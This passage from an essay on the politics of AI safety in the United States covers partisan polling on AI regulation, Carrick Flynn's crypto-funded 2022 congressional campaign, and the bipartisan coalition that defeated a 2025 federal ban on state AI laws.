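The act still achieved more than the 2009 bill, which had a little Republican support and changed nothing. Companies don't tear down finished solar farms when a tax credit ends. But the act's main provisions lasted about three years, while the Montreal Protocol is still in force after nearly forty. Polarization can help pass a law, but it also gives the other party a reason to repeal that law as soon as it can.

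This route would be harder for AI safety than it was for clean energy. Senate rules keep provisions out of a reconciliation bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. One party could use such a bill to fund safety research, but a law requiring companies to test their models would normally need 60 votes. Neither party has held that many seats since early 2010, so unless a majority abolishes the 60-vote rule, federal safety requirements need some support from both parties. A party that controls a state legislature can pass safety requirements there without the other party's votes.

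Safety rules would also have fewer defenders. A family that loses its health insurance notices at once and may call its senator, but nobody can point to the disaster that a safety test prevented.

### Is AI already a party issue?

Most Democrats and most Republicans want more regulation of AI, but Democrats want it more, and the size of the gap depends on the question. The gap is widest on whether the risks are "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026) and whether AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC poll, reported in Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). It appears about as wide on whether the government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026; University of Southern California survey, reported in Millman, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation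 of AI*, 2026).

The parties are closer when pollsters ask simply whether people want more regulation, as in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), or whether advanced models should be formally reviewed before release, as in an AI Policy Institute poll in the Star-Telegram. They almost agree in *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between safety and innovation. Navigator is a progressive pollster and the AI Policy Institute favors regulation, so their choice of questions may have raised support somewhat.

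| Survey (2026) | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Labow, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Millman, October | Government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | 18 |
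| Navigator Research, October | Wants more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Star-Telegram, June | Supports review before release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Puts safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |

These gaps are smaller than the partisan gap on regulation in general. In a December 2025 poll published by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress (2025), 65% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation of business than about too much. For AI, the figures were 71% and 62%. Under Campbell and Kay's theory, Republicans should play down a problem whose usual remedy is regulation. That may explain some of the gap on how serious the risks are, but most Republicans don't seem to see AI rules the way they see other rules for business.

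Fear of extinction also crosses party lines. In a survey reported by the Cobb County Courier, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI will threaten the future of humanity. The researchers expected a partisan divide on strict regulation but did not find one.

The gap shows little sign of growing so far. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed largely the same people in early 2026 and again that summer. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, though changes this small could be chance.

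The parties do differ on some related questions. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans are more likely to stress competition with China and economic growth, while Democrats care more about environmental harm. Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had become far more hostile, according to The Washington Times (2026). If Democrats come to see AI companies as Trump's allies, Republicans may start to defend those companies for the same reason.

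Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Two other polls from September show different parties ahead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports a significant Democratic advantage.

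That may not last, because the parties have more reason to compete over an issue once voters care about it. In December 2025, only 7% of Navigator's respondents put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026 the share was 21%, about the same as for crime or taxes, and some candidates in the midterms were already campaigning on voters' anger at AI companies.

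Majorities in both parties are also less reassuring than they look. In 2001, most Republicans still agreed with most Democrats on the cause of global warming, but the parties were already 20 points apart. Several of the gaps on AI are now about that wide. Republican voters have not followed Trump on AI as closely as they came to follow their leaders on climate, perhaps because many have not yet noticed his position. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republican voters approved of his AI policy, 18% disapproved, and 42% were not sure.

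## Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign for Congress

Before 2022, effective altruists took part in elections mostly as private citizens. Moskovitz and Tuna, for example, pledged $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump in 2016. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the EA careers group 80,000 Hours, also opposed Trump publicly. EA organizations generally stayed neutral, as American charities must. In 2022, effective altruists made their first big attempt to elect one of their own to Congress, and it failed badly.

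### The argument in 2020

EA Forum users had already debated when such an attempt would be justified. A few weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Ian David Moss, who had just withdrawn his unpopular post about helping Democrats, made the general case in *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?* (2020).

Moss accepted that elections usually fail the test of neglectedness, but thought 2020 was an exception because so much depended on the result. Trump's administration had disbanded the White House pandemic team, left the Paris climate agreement and stopped funding the World Health Organization. For future elections, Moss proposed an independent panel to review candidates and ballot measures. The panel would consider how well a candidate's aims matched EA priorities, how much difference a victory would make, how badly the effort might backfire and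 whether the movement had a good way to help.

One commenter replied that effective altruists got results by working quietly in technical jobs, and that a campaign for one party could draw their other projects into partisan conflict. For example, a bill to protect future generations might fail because legislators saw its backers as Democrats. The commenter thought the danger would be smaller if people acted individually, the movement's best-known figures stayed out, and both parties received help. A forum moderator, writing in a personal capacity, would have trusted the panel more if it usually advised backing nobody.

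Moss did not expect a split, because fewer than 1% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey had called themselves right-wing. But another commenter said they were afraid to say anything publicly that might sound favorable to Trump. If others felt the same, the forum's apparent agreement was partly due to people keeping their disagreement to themselves.

The thread also contained a small example of how easily evidence becomes one-sided. Moss wrote that 17 of the 18 states with the most COVID-19 cases per person had voted for Trump in 2016. A reader pointed out that about eight of the 12 states with the most deaths per person had not voted for him. Neither figure is enough to judge how well each party handled the pandemic, because the virus reached large, mostly Democratic cities first, when doctors had few tests.

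### The race in Oregon

Oregon gained a House seat after the 2020 census, in a new district stretching from Portland's southwestern suburbs past Salem. Voters there had backed Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 55% to 42%, and nine Democrats entered the primary.

Carrick Flynn grew up poor in Vernonia, a small Oregon town, and lost his home to a flood before attending Yale Law School (VanderHart, 2022, *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?*). He later helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Although he knew the AI safety movement well, he ran on preventing pandemics. He wanted to revive a policy he had helped write, which was included in a White House proposal but which Congress left out of the 2021 infrastructure law. Oregon voters had other concerns, and Flynn's website put pandemics below jobs, health care and bipartisanship.

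In February 2022 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Flynn's former boss at Oxford and by then a biosecurity grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, published *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention* on the EA Forum. The sum was the most one person could legally give for the primary and general elections combined. Snyder-Beattie told readers to donate if they thought a Flynn victory would do more good than $50 million in donations.

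That rule implies that $5,800 would have raised Flynn's chance of winning by about one in 8,600. At the same rate, the $1.15 million the campaign eventually raised would have added about two percentage points. So the argument did not require Flynn to be the favorite. One donor explains in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* that he spoke to the campaign team, concluded Flynn's chances weren't great, and donated anyway.

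Much more money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and by then the best-known EA donor. He had given $5 million to a pro-Biden group in 2020. Protect Our Future PAC launched in January 2022 to elect champions of pandemic prevention, and Bankman-Fried supplied $23 million of the first $28 million it raised, according to FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* lists $10,452,690 spent supporting Flynn and $935,705 spent opposing Andrea Salinas, his strongest rival.

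Two other super PACs helped Flynn, and both had taken money from Bankman-Fried or his committee. Monahan (2022) reported in *Nancy Pelosi's House Majority PAC Received $6 Million From Crypto Billionaire* that Bankman-Fried gave $6 million on April 4 to House Majority PAC, which had ties to Speaker Nancy Pelosi. A week after the donation, news broke that this PAC was spending about $1 million on Flynn, although it normally stayed out of primaries. The PAC said that backing Flynn would help Democrats keep the House. Flynn's rivals suspected a deal, but nobody has proved one.

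The third group, Justice Unites Us, said its mission was to support Asian Americans in politics. It spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) revealed that the group's only donor was Protect Our Future, which it did not have to disclose until three days after the primary. The group's first filing named a health-care organization that knew nothing about the donation, a mistake the group called a typo.

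Six of Flynn's rivals jointly denounced House Majority PAC, and five of them told reporters that its spending was "a slap in the face to every Democratic voter and volunteer in Oregon", AP reported. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, called the intervention "flat-out wrong". BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, was backing Salinas, a Latina state legislator, and began spending for her ten days later. Flynn had been unpopular with his rivals even before this. When the Portland newspaper Willamette Week asked five of them whom they would vote for other than themselves, none chose Flynn (*Candidates for Oregon's New Congressional Seat Agree on One Thing*, 2022).

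In the last week Protect Our Future started attacking Salinas. One ad labeled her a "Drug Company Lobbyist". An EA Forum user checked the ad's citations and found that the source for this label described her as a lobbyist for public-employee unions. The closest thing to a drug-company client the user could find was Express Scripts, a pharmacy-benefits company that was one of her 11 clients in 2014 and gave her campaign $250 in 2018. Several forum members who had wanted Flynn to win were dismayed.

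### The result and the cost per vote

Salinas won 26,101 votes (36.8%) and Flynn came second with 13,052 (18.4%), according to the state's *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes*.

Protect Our Future alone spent about $873 for each vote Flynn received. With the other two super PACs and Flynn's own campaign, the total was roughly $14.4 million, or $1,100 a vote. The table compares this with the figures for four of his rivals, using campaign spending from Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)*.

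| Candidate | Votes | Share | Spending | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Flynn | 13,052 | 18.4% | $14.4 million | $1,100 |
| Cody Reynolds | 7,951 | 11.2% | $2.7 million | $340 |
| Matt West | 5,658 | 8.0% | $1.3 million | $236 |
| Andrea Salinas | 26,101 | 36.8% | $4.9 million | $188 |
| Loretta Smith | 7,064 | 10.0% | $0.4 million | $51 |

Salinas's figure is too high for the primary because it includes her general-election campaign and about $1.5 million from BOLD PAC. Smith, a former county commissioner, got more than half as many votes as Flynn with about a fortieth of the money.

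These are averages, and Flynn would have won some votes without any super PAC, so each vote the outside money added must have cost more than the average. He lost by 13,049 votes. Even at his average cost, catching Salinas would have taken another $14 million, and more ads were unlikely to move voters who had already seen dozens. A local Democratic organizer recalled seeing three of his ads in a single hour of television.

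The money probably made a difference. A commenter quoted in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* notes that political scientists generally doubt that donations change many results, but are a little more optimistic about their effect for lesser-known candidates. Flynn was almost unknown in the district a few months before the vote, but he finished ahead of seven other candidates.

### What the community learned

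The main post-mortem, Daniel Eth's *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022), appeared on the EA Forum within hours of the defeat. Eth blamed Flynn's inexperience, his lack of local allies and his long absence from Oregon. Flynn had moved back only in 2020, and opponents emphasized that he had voted in just two of the previous 30 elections. The connection to cryptocurrency also hurt him more than Eth had expected.

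Although Flynn lost two to one, Eth was encouraged that he had come second despite these handicaps, most of which a future candidate could avoid by holding local office first. Eth made the very hopeful guess that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to a community and practiced the necessary skills.

The Oregon organizer, who chaired a Democratic group that had hosted Flynn at a forum, disagreed with much of this. She thought he remained an enigma. His website claimed that he had directed a billion dollars to health programs for children, and voters asked her what that meant. In federal records, she found fewer than ten contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas. Such records often leave out small gifts, but the gap is still striking, and anyone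 could have checked it before the election.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias attributed more of the defeat to bad luck. He argued that Salinas was the only candidate that year who gave BOLD PAC a realistic chance to add a Hispanic Democrat to the House, so Flynn happened to run into a well-funded group with its own plans. Another commenter objected that BOLD PAC spent nothing until after House Majority PAC had stepped in, so its spending looked like a response to Flynn's backers. The dates support this objection, but BOLD PAC might have helped Salinas anyway.

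Protect Our Future's other races are better evidence than either theory. ProPublica lists 18 House candidates whom the committee supported through August 2022, and 15 of them won their primaries. This suggests that voters will accept a candidate with this kind of backing, but it doesn't show that the money won those races, because several of the candidates were incumbents or clear favorites. Candidates could also win without having held office. Maxwell Frost, a 25-year-old activist from Orlando, Florida, did so with almost $1 million of the committee's help, though he had organized in the area for years.

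A single defeat is weak evidence about whether electoral work is worthwhile. Suppose a donor had thought it equally likely that campaigns like Flynn's win 30% of the time and that they win 5% of the time. After one loss, she should still give the 30% view a probability of about 42%. The margin should lower that probability further, since Flynn got only half as many votes as the winner despite more than $13 million in outside support. The race is therefore fairly good evidence against spending huge sums on a newcomer with few local supporters, but much weaker evidence against modest donations to established politicians.

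It also leaves open whether lobbying would have worked better. The organizer thought donors could have achieved more by approaching Salinas about pandemics, and recommended getting to know committee chairs, who have far more power than new members. But Flynn's supporters wanted a member of Congress who would make pandemics a top priority, and a lobbyist can't easily create that commitment in a legislator with 20 other causes.

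Some members worried more about the campaign's effect on their own discussions. One reader of Snyder-Beattie's appeal warned that posts like it made the forum's debates less reliable. Eth saw this happen when betting markets gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each. Some supporters concluded that the race would be close, so a small donation might decide it. But even odds can also mean that one candidate will win easily and nobody knows which. Eth thought the same people would have noticed this in any other context.

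### After FTX collapsed

Eth had also found that the bad press about Flynn and Bankman-Fried barely touched effective altruism. That changed six months later, when FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, owing its customers billions of dollars. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said he had used more than $100 million in customers' money for political donations, so some of the money spent to support Flynn may have belonged to FTX customers.

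After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried, who had looked like a Democratic donor, told an interviewer that he had given about as much to Republicans and had kept those gifts secret because reporters would have been outraged. Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, had given more than $20 million to Republican candidates and groups in his own name, some of it through a conservative-looking super PAC called American Dream Federal Action. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to make contributions that were unlawful because the money had come from Bankman-Fried's businesses. Nishad Singh, another executive, admitted to playing a similar role for Democratic causes. Singh was also the named donor of $1 million to Protect Our Future.

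Prosecutors quoted a message in which Salame described a plan to replace anti-crypto politicians in both parties with pro-crypto ones. Flynn's rivals had said for months that crypto donors must want something. Nothing suggests that Flynn knew of such a plan or cared about cryptocurrency, but his rivals had judged his backer more accurately than most effective altruists had.

The scandal also undermined one of the remedies suggested in 2020, which was to support both Republicans and Democrats. Doing so openly can earn a movement a reputation for fairness, but Bankman-Fried hid his Republican donations. They earned him no such reputation at the time, and when they became public, they looked like part of the fraud.

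The damage to EA political giving is hard to measure, but some of it was immediate. FTX's new managers asked politicians to return the money, and Guarding Against Pandemics, the advocacy group run by Bankman-Fried's brother, lost its major funder. Later candidates with EA donors had to expect questions about Bankman-Fried. In 2026, AI safety donors backed Alex Bores for Congress. Unlike Flynn, Bores had a local record, as a sitting New York legislator.

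### Backlash against groups that seek power

Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) offers a general explanation for reactions like Oregon's, although it does not discuss Flynn. Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, called the AI safety movement "structurally power-seeking". He meant that, whatever its motives, it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, such as raising large sums, placing people in government and steering jobs toward those who share its concerns. Ngo argued that outsiders can't easily check whether a group wants power for good reasons, so they often judge it by how much power it would gain, and they push back.

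He accepted that the movement needed some power to get anything done, but he expected struggles over AI to attract people who are extremely good at winning them, which would make power-seeking strategies riskier. He recommended work that outsiders can see as legitimate, such as informing the public and preventing any group from gaining too much control. He also thought officials' competence mattered more than whether they already worried about AI, because the dangers would become obvious to more people with time.

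Much of the Oregon race fits Ngo's account. Critics asked who was paying and why an outsider deserved so much help, but hardly anyone attacked pandemic prevention. Flynn's sincerity did not protect him. Bankman-Fried had said on a podcast that worrying about the public relations of doing good was useful only up to a point. Ngo, by contrast, thought that people often overestimate how much bad publicity matters but that the damage builds up over time.

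Eth noted that opponents also called the committee's other candidates tools of the crypto industry, and that the accusation mostly failed. Those candidates may have had the legitimacy that Ngo recommends, through years of local work. Or they may have attracted less attention, since the committee spent at most about $2 million on any of them. Eth doubted that voters would react very differently to $2 million and $10 million, but rival campaigns and reporters noticed the larger sum.

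The people who pushed back in Oregon also had their own interests. Flynn's rivals wanted the seat, and BOLD PAC wanted another Hispanic member of Congress. A group planning a campaign can therefore predict some of the backlash by asking who would lose if the campaign succeeded.

A later commenter argued that Ngo's post missed the larger problem. The commenter expected AI to become a partisan issue as voters pay more attention to it, whatever the movement does, unless the United States changes its electoral system. That may be right about AI, but partisanship can't explain the anger in Oregon, where Democrats were fighting other Democrats. An AI safety group could stay bipartisan and still provoke the same anger if it spent $11 million in a district where almost none of its candidate's donors lived.

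## The cross-party coalition against a ban on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, AI safety groups and allies from both the left and the right defeated a clause in a federal bill. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. It was an attempt at preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject.

### The ten-year ban

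House Republicans put the ban into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending changes that was Donald Trump's top legislative priority that year. The ban covered any state or local law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". According to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, this included laws on facial recognition and chatbots, and new state rules on AI in hiring, housing and government benefits.

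Congress had overridden state laws before, for example when it set uniform trucking rules in 1994. But it had almost never done so without passing a federal rule to replace them, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The House passed the bill containing the ban by one vote in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for it and later admitted she had not known the ban was in it.

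Republicans were using budget reconciliation, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal funding. To get part of a new $500 million fund for internet access, a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. If it took the money and broke the terms, it could also lose its share of an older $42.5 billion program. This put the most pressure on rural, mostly Republican states. Montana and New York stood to get similar amounts from the older program, but Obsolete calculates that Montana's share equaled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York.

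The ban's supporters included the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), which describes the measure as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies while China caught up. Schneier's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) replied that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with local rules. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, disagreed with much of the industry and called the ban "far too blunt an instrument".

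### Opponents on the left and right

Democrats saw the ban as a gift to large companies. Branch's *Stop AI Preemption*, a brief for the consumer group Public Citizen, warned that the ban would leave people unprotected from discriminatory software, deepfakes and AI surveillance. More than 140 civil society groups signed a protest organized by Demand Progress.

According to Obsolete, some Republicans, like Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, opposed the ban because they disliked special treatment for big technology companies, while others cared about states' rights. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had signed child-safety rules on AI and did not want the federal government to cancel them. Greene said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* counts 17 Republican governors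 among the critics, along with 40 state attorneys general, a group Obsolete describes as bipartisan.

The two camps often used the same arguments. In *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, published on Fox News, Cochrane (2025) objected to the ban on grounds that most labor unions would have accepted.

Ordinary partisanship helped the coalition. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring the largest AI developers to guard against catastrophic accidents. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it after Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats opposed it. A year later, a consultant to the ban's opponents told Obsolete that the industry had made it harder to get help from Democrats again by attaching the ban to Trump's tax bill. Democratic senators were going to vote against that bill anyway.

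### The last weekend

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so four of them voting with every Democrat could remove the ban. Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had reportedly signed a letter against it, and a few others had doubts.

On Sunday, June 29, Cruz reached a deal with Blackburn to shorten the ban from ten years to five and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn had long campaigned for a federal child-safety law, and Tennessee's music industry had won a state law against AI imitations of singers.

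That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis of the new text. To keep its exemption, a state law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies could have sued over almost any law on that ground. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Meanwhile, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, were reportedly phoning Blackburn's office. By Monday night she had abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in sponsoring an amendment to delete the ban. *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) reports that the amendment passed 99–1 in the early hours of July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

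The margin overstates how secure the result was. Neil Chilson, a prominent supporter of the ban, said that the opponents had won very narrowly, and that Republican leaders, once they knew they had lost, had planned a unanimous vote to reunite their party. The LessWrong post *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* opposes the ban but accepts this explanation. Cruz, who had written the clause, voted to delete it.

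AI safety groups can claim some of the credit. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, suggests that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the groups that built much of the coalition. The Future of Life Institute, another safety group, also lobbied against the ban. Few people in the movement know Republican offices as well as the institute's chief lobbyist, Jason Van Beek, who worked on the 2004 campaign of John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and then spent two decades as a Senate aide.

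The risk of extinction played almost no part in the public argument. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* names the podcaster Joe Rogan as the main exception. According to Transformer, a narrower ban covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. Nobody can test that, but Blackburn's behavior supports it. She was ready to accept five years without state laws on catastrophic risk as long as children and musicians kept their protections.

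The ban's defeat still mattered for catastrophic risk, because the original House text would have made two later state laws unenforceable. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

### Preemption after the vote

Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, soon tried again, and Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill in late 2025. That attempt failed too. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to the same mix of child-safety groups, Bannon's wing of the Republican Party, safety advocates and left-wingers such as Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont.

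Trump then acted without Congress, so the coalition could not stop him by winning a Senate vote. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had disliked parts of the original from the start, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

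In Congress, supporters of preempting state AI laws began to offer federal rules in return. LawAI had predicted that Republicans would have to offer real federal rules, because outside reconciliation a ban needed 60 votes in the Senate, including seven Democrats. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required the leading developers to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

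In July Obernolte and Trahan joined Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, in backing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as risk assessments, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for developers in those areas, but would not affect state rules for people and businesses that use AI or state protections for minors.

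None of this has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved by mid-September 2026 had reached the House floor.

### Why blocking is easier than bargaining

In his late 2025 essay *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht warned that this coalition would be much better at stopping laws than at passing them. He argued that a ten-year ban threatens every member's favorite law, so a child-safety group and a labor union can oppose it together without agreeing on anything else. Once they have to write a law, they want different things. A union worried about layoffs would rather have a bill about layoffs than one about testing advanced models.

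Safety advocates hope to add their own clauses to a popular bill on children or jobs, but Leicht expects those clauses to be cut first. If a senator offers a needed vote for a child-safety bill on the condition that its sponsors remove a section on testing for catastrophic risks, the child-safety groups have little reason to refuse. Leicht argues that as voters come to care more about AI, the safety advocates' stronger partners will gain influence and need them less. He therefore recommended an early trade with the industry, in which Congress would override a fairly wide range of state laws in exchange for narrow but strong federal rules on the most advanced models. He also advised against waiting for the midterms, which could make the subject more partisan.

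The June draft came close to this trade, and most of the coalition attacked it. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. *The Flood*, an essay Leicht published the following month, describes the advertisements as "silent on the safety merits". One used images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht doubted that the draft would have passed even without the attacks, and thought the greater harm was that other legislators who want to work on AI safety but disagree with the coalition on something else would learn to keep quiet.

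Leicht concedes that the safety groups refused because they thought the offers would get better. The offers made since 2025 provide a rough test of whether they were right.

| Proposal | What states would lose | New federal duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | Most AI laws, for five years, with some exceptions | None |
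| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits twice a year for leading developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Risk assessments, independent audits, incident reports |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal rules | As in the FRONTIER Act |

On paper, the terms have moved steadily toward what the safety groups wanted. By November 19, Trahan, whom ARI had attacked in the summer, was calling for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. The advertisements may have influenced her, but so may the hostility of her Democratic colleagues or the election, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

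Leicht's advice not to wait looks worse than it did in 2025. But a better bill would help only if it could become law. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto the result. Companies that wanted one national standard would gain little from a bill that let California set a stricter standard, so they have less reason to persuade Republicans to vote for it.

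A standoff like this can last for years, as it has in privacy law. California passed a data privacy law in 2018, and disagreement over preemption has blocked recent federal privacy bills, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes. Privacy advocates could accept this because California's law stayed in force and many companies adjusted to it. AI safety groups could likewise accept a stalemate that leaves SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force. But if they believe states can't handle the worst risks alone, for example because a state can't negotiate with China, each year of stalemate is worse for them than it was for the privacy groups.

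Politicians from opposite sides may also be able to agree on specific rules, not just on what to block. In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing program before releasing them. The bill attracted little support in Congress, which fits Leicht's argument, but its sponsors come from the two groups that supposedly can't agree on a specific rule.

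### Left, right or neither

The moratorium fight persuaded many people in the movement that they needed allies, but it didn't settle which ones. Those who favor the left argue that a few companies are putting everyone at risk to make money, and that progressives have spent decades organizing against corporate power of this kind. In February 2026 Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction from AI, at their institute in Berkeley. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* treats the meeting as a sign that even researchers who once avoided mass politics have changed their minds.

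Alex McCoy, who organizes left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that arguments about safety will never outweigh the industry's money unless large groups of voters stand behind them. Hundreds of people will turn up to protest about jobs, surveillance or a data center near a school, but at most a couple of hundred came when activists tried to rally people in San Francisco in March 2026 around the dangers of superintelligent AI. In a 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy concludes that the cause needs a coalition to get onto the agenda at all, whereas Leicht fears that coalition partners will push it off.

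The left may not want the alliance, though. A former Biden official told Politico that Washington's left thinks effective altruists "are the devil". Progressive groups might also expect an ally to take positions on policing, immigration or Gaza, and each position would lose it some Republican votes. Democrats also do not reliably support regulation. In 2024, Pelosi opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it.

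The case for engaging with the right rests mostly on who holds office. Trump will be president until January 2029, which may include the years that matter most if AI timelines are short. Republican votes also decided the moratorium fight, because every Democrat was already opposed. More meetings with sympathetic Democratic offices would have changed nothing, so it made more sense to spend a whole weekend calling Blackburn's office. Hawley, Blackburn and DeSantis distrust technology companies for reasons of their own, and religious conservatives may dislike the idea of building a mind greater than a human one.

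These Republicans are vulnerable to pressure when the president disagrees with them. Van Beek told Obsolete that Greene would face "unbelievable pressure" if her vote alone blocked Trump's tax bill. The Senate removed the clause before that could happen. The movement lost its loudest Republican ally in the House when Greene left Congress in January 2026, after falling out with Trump mainly over other matters.

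Leicht thinks the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could waste both. *The Flood* therefore proposes many separate organizations, so that a Republican hawk and a left-wing populist could each hear the case for safety from people they trust. McCoy calls this kind of reluctance "anti-politics" and argues that Congress will write AI laws for whichever organized groups show up. Both want more people arguing for safety in more parts of the electorate, but Leicht wants them to be able to disagree about everything else, including preemption.

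The best allies also depend on the policy. An international treaty to pause AI would appeal to many progressives, but conservatives who fear AI just as much may oppose it. Protecting AI models from Chinese spies is easier for Republicans to support. A law on independent audits needs votes from both parties, and groups that campaign for it have the most to lose from aligning with either one.

### Is neutrality available?

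The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic suggests that the movement can only partly choose how politicians see it, contrary to what has been assumed so far.

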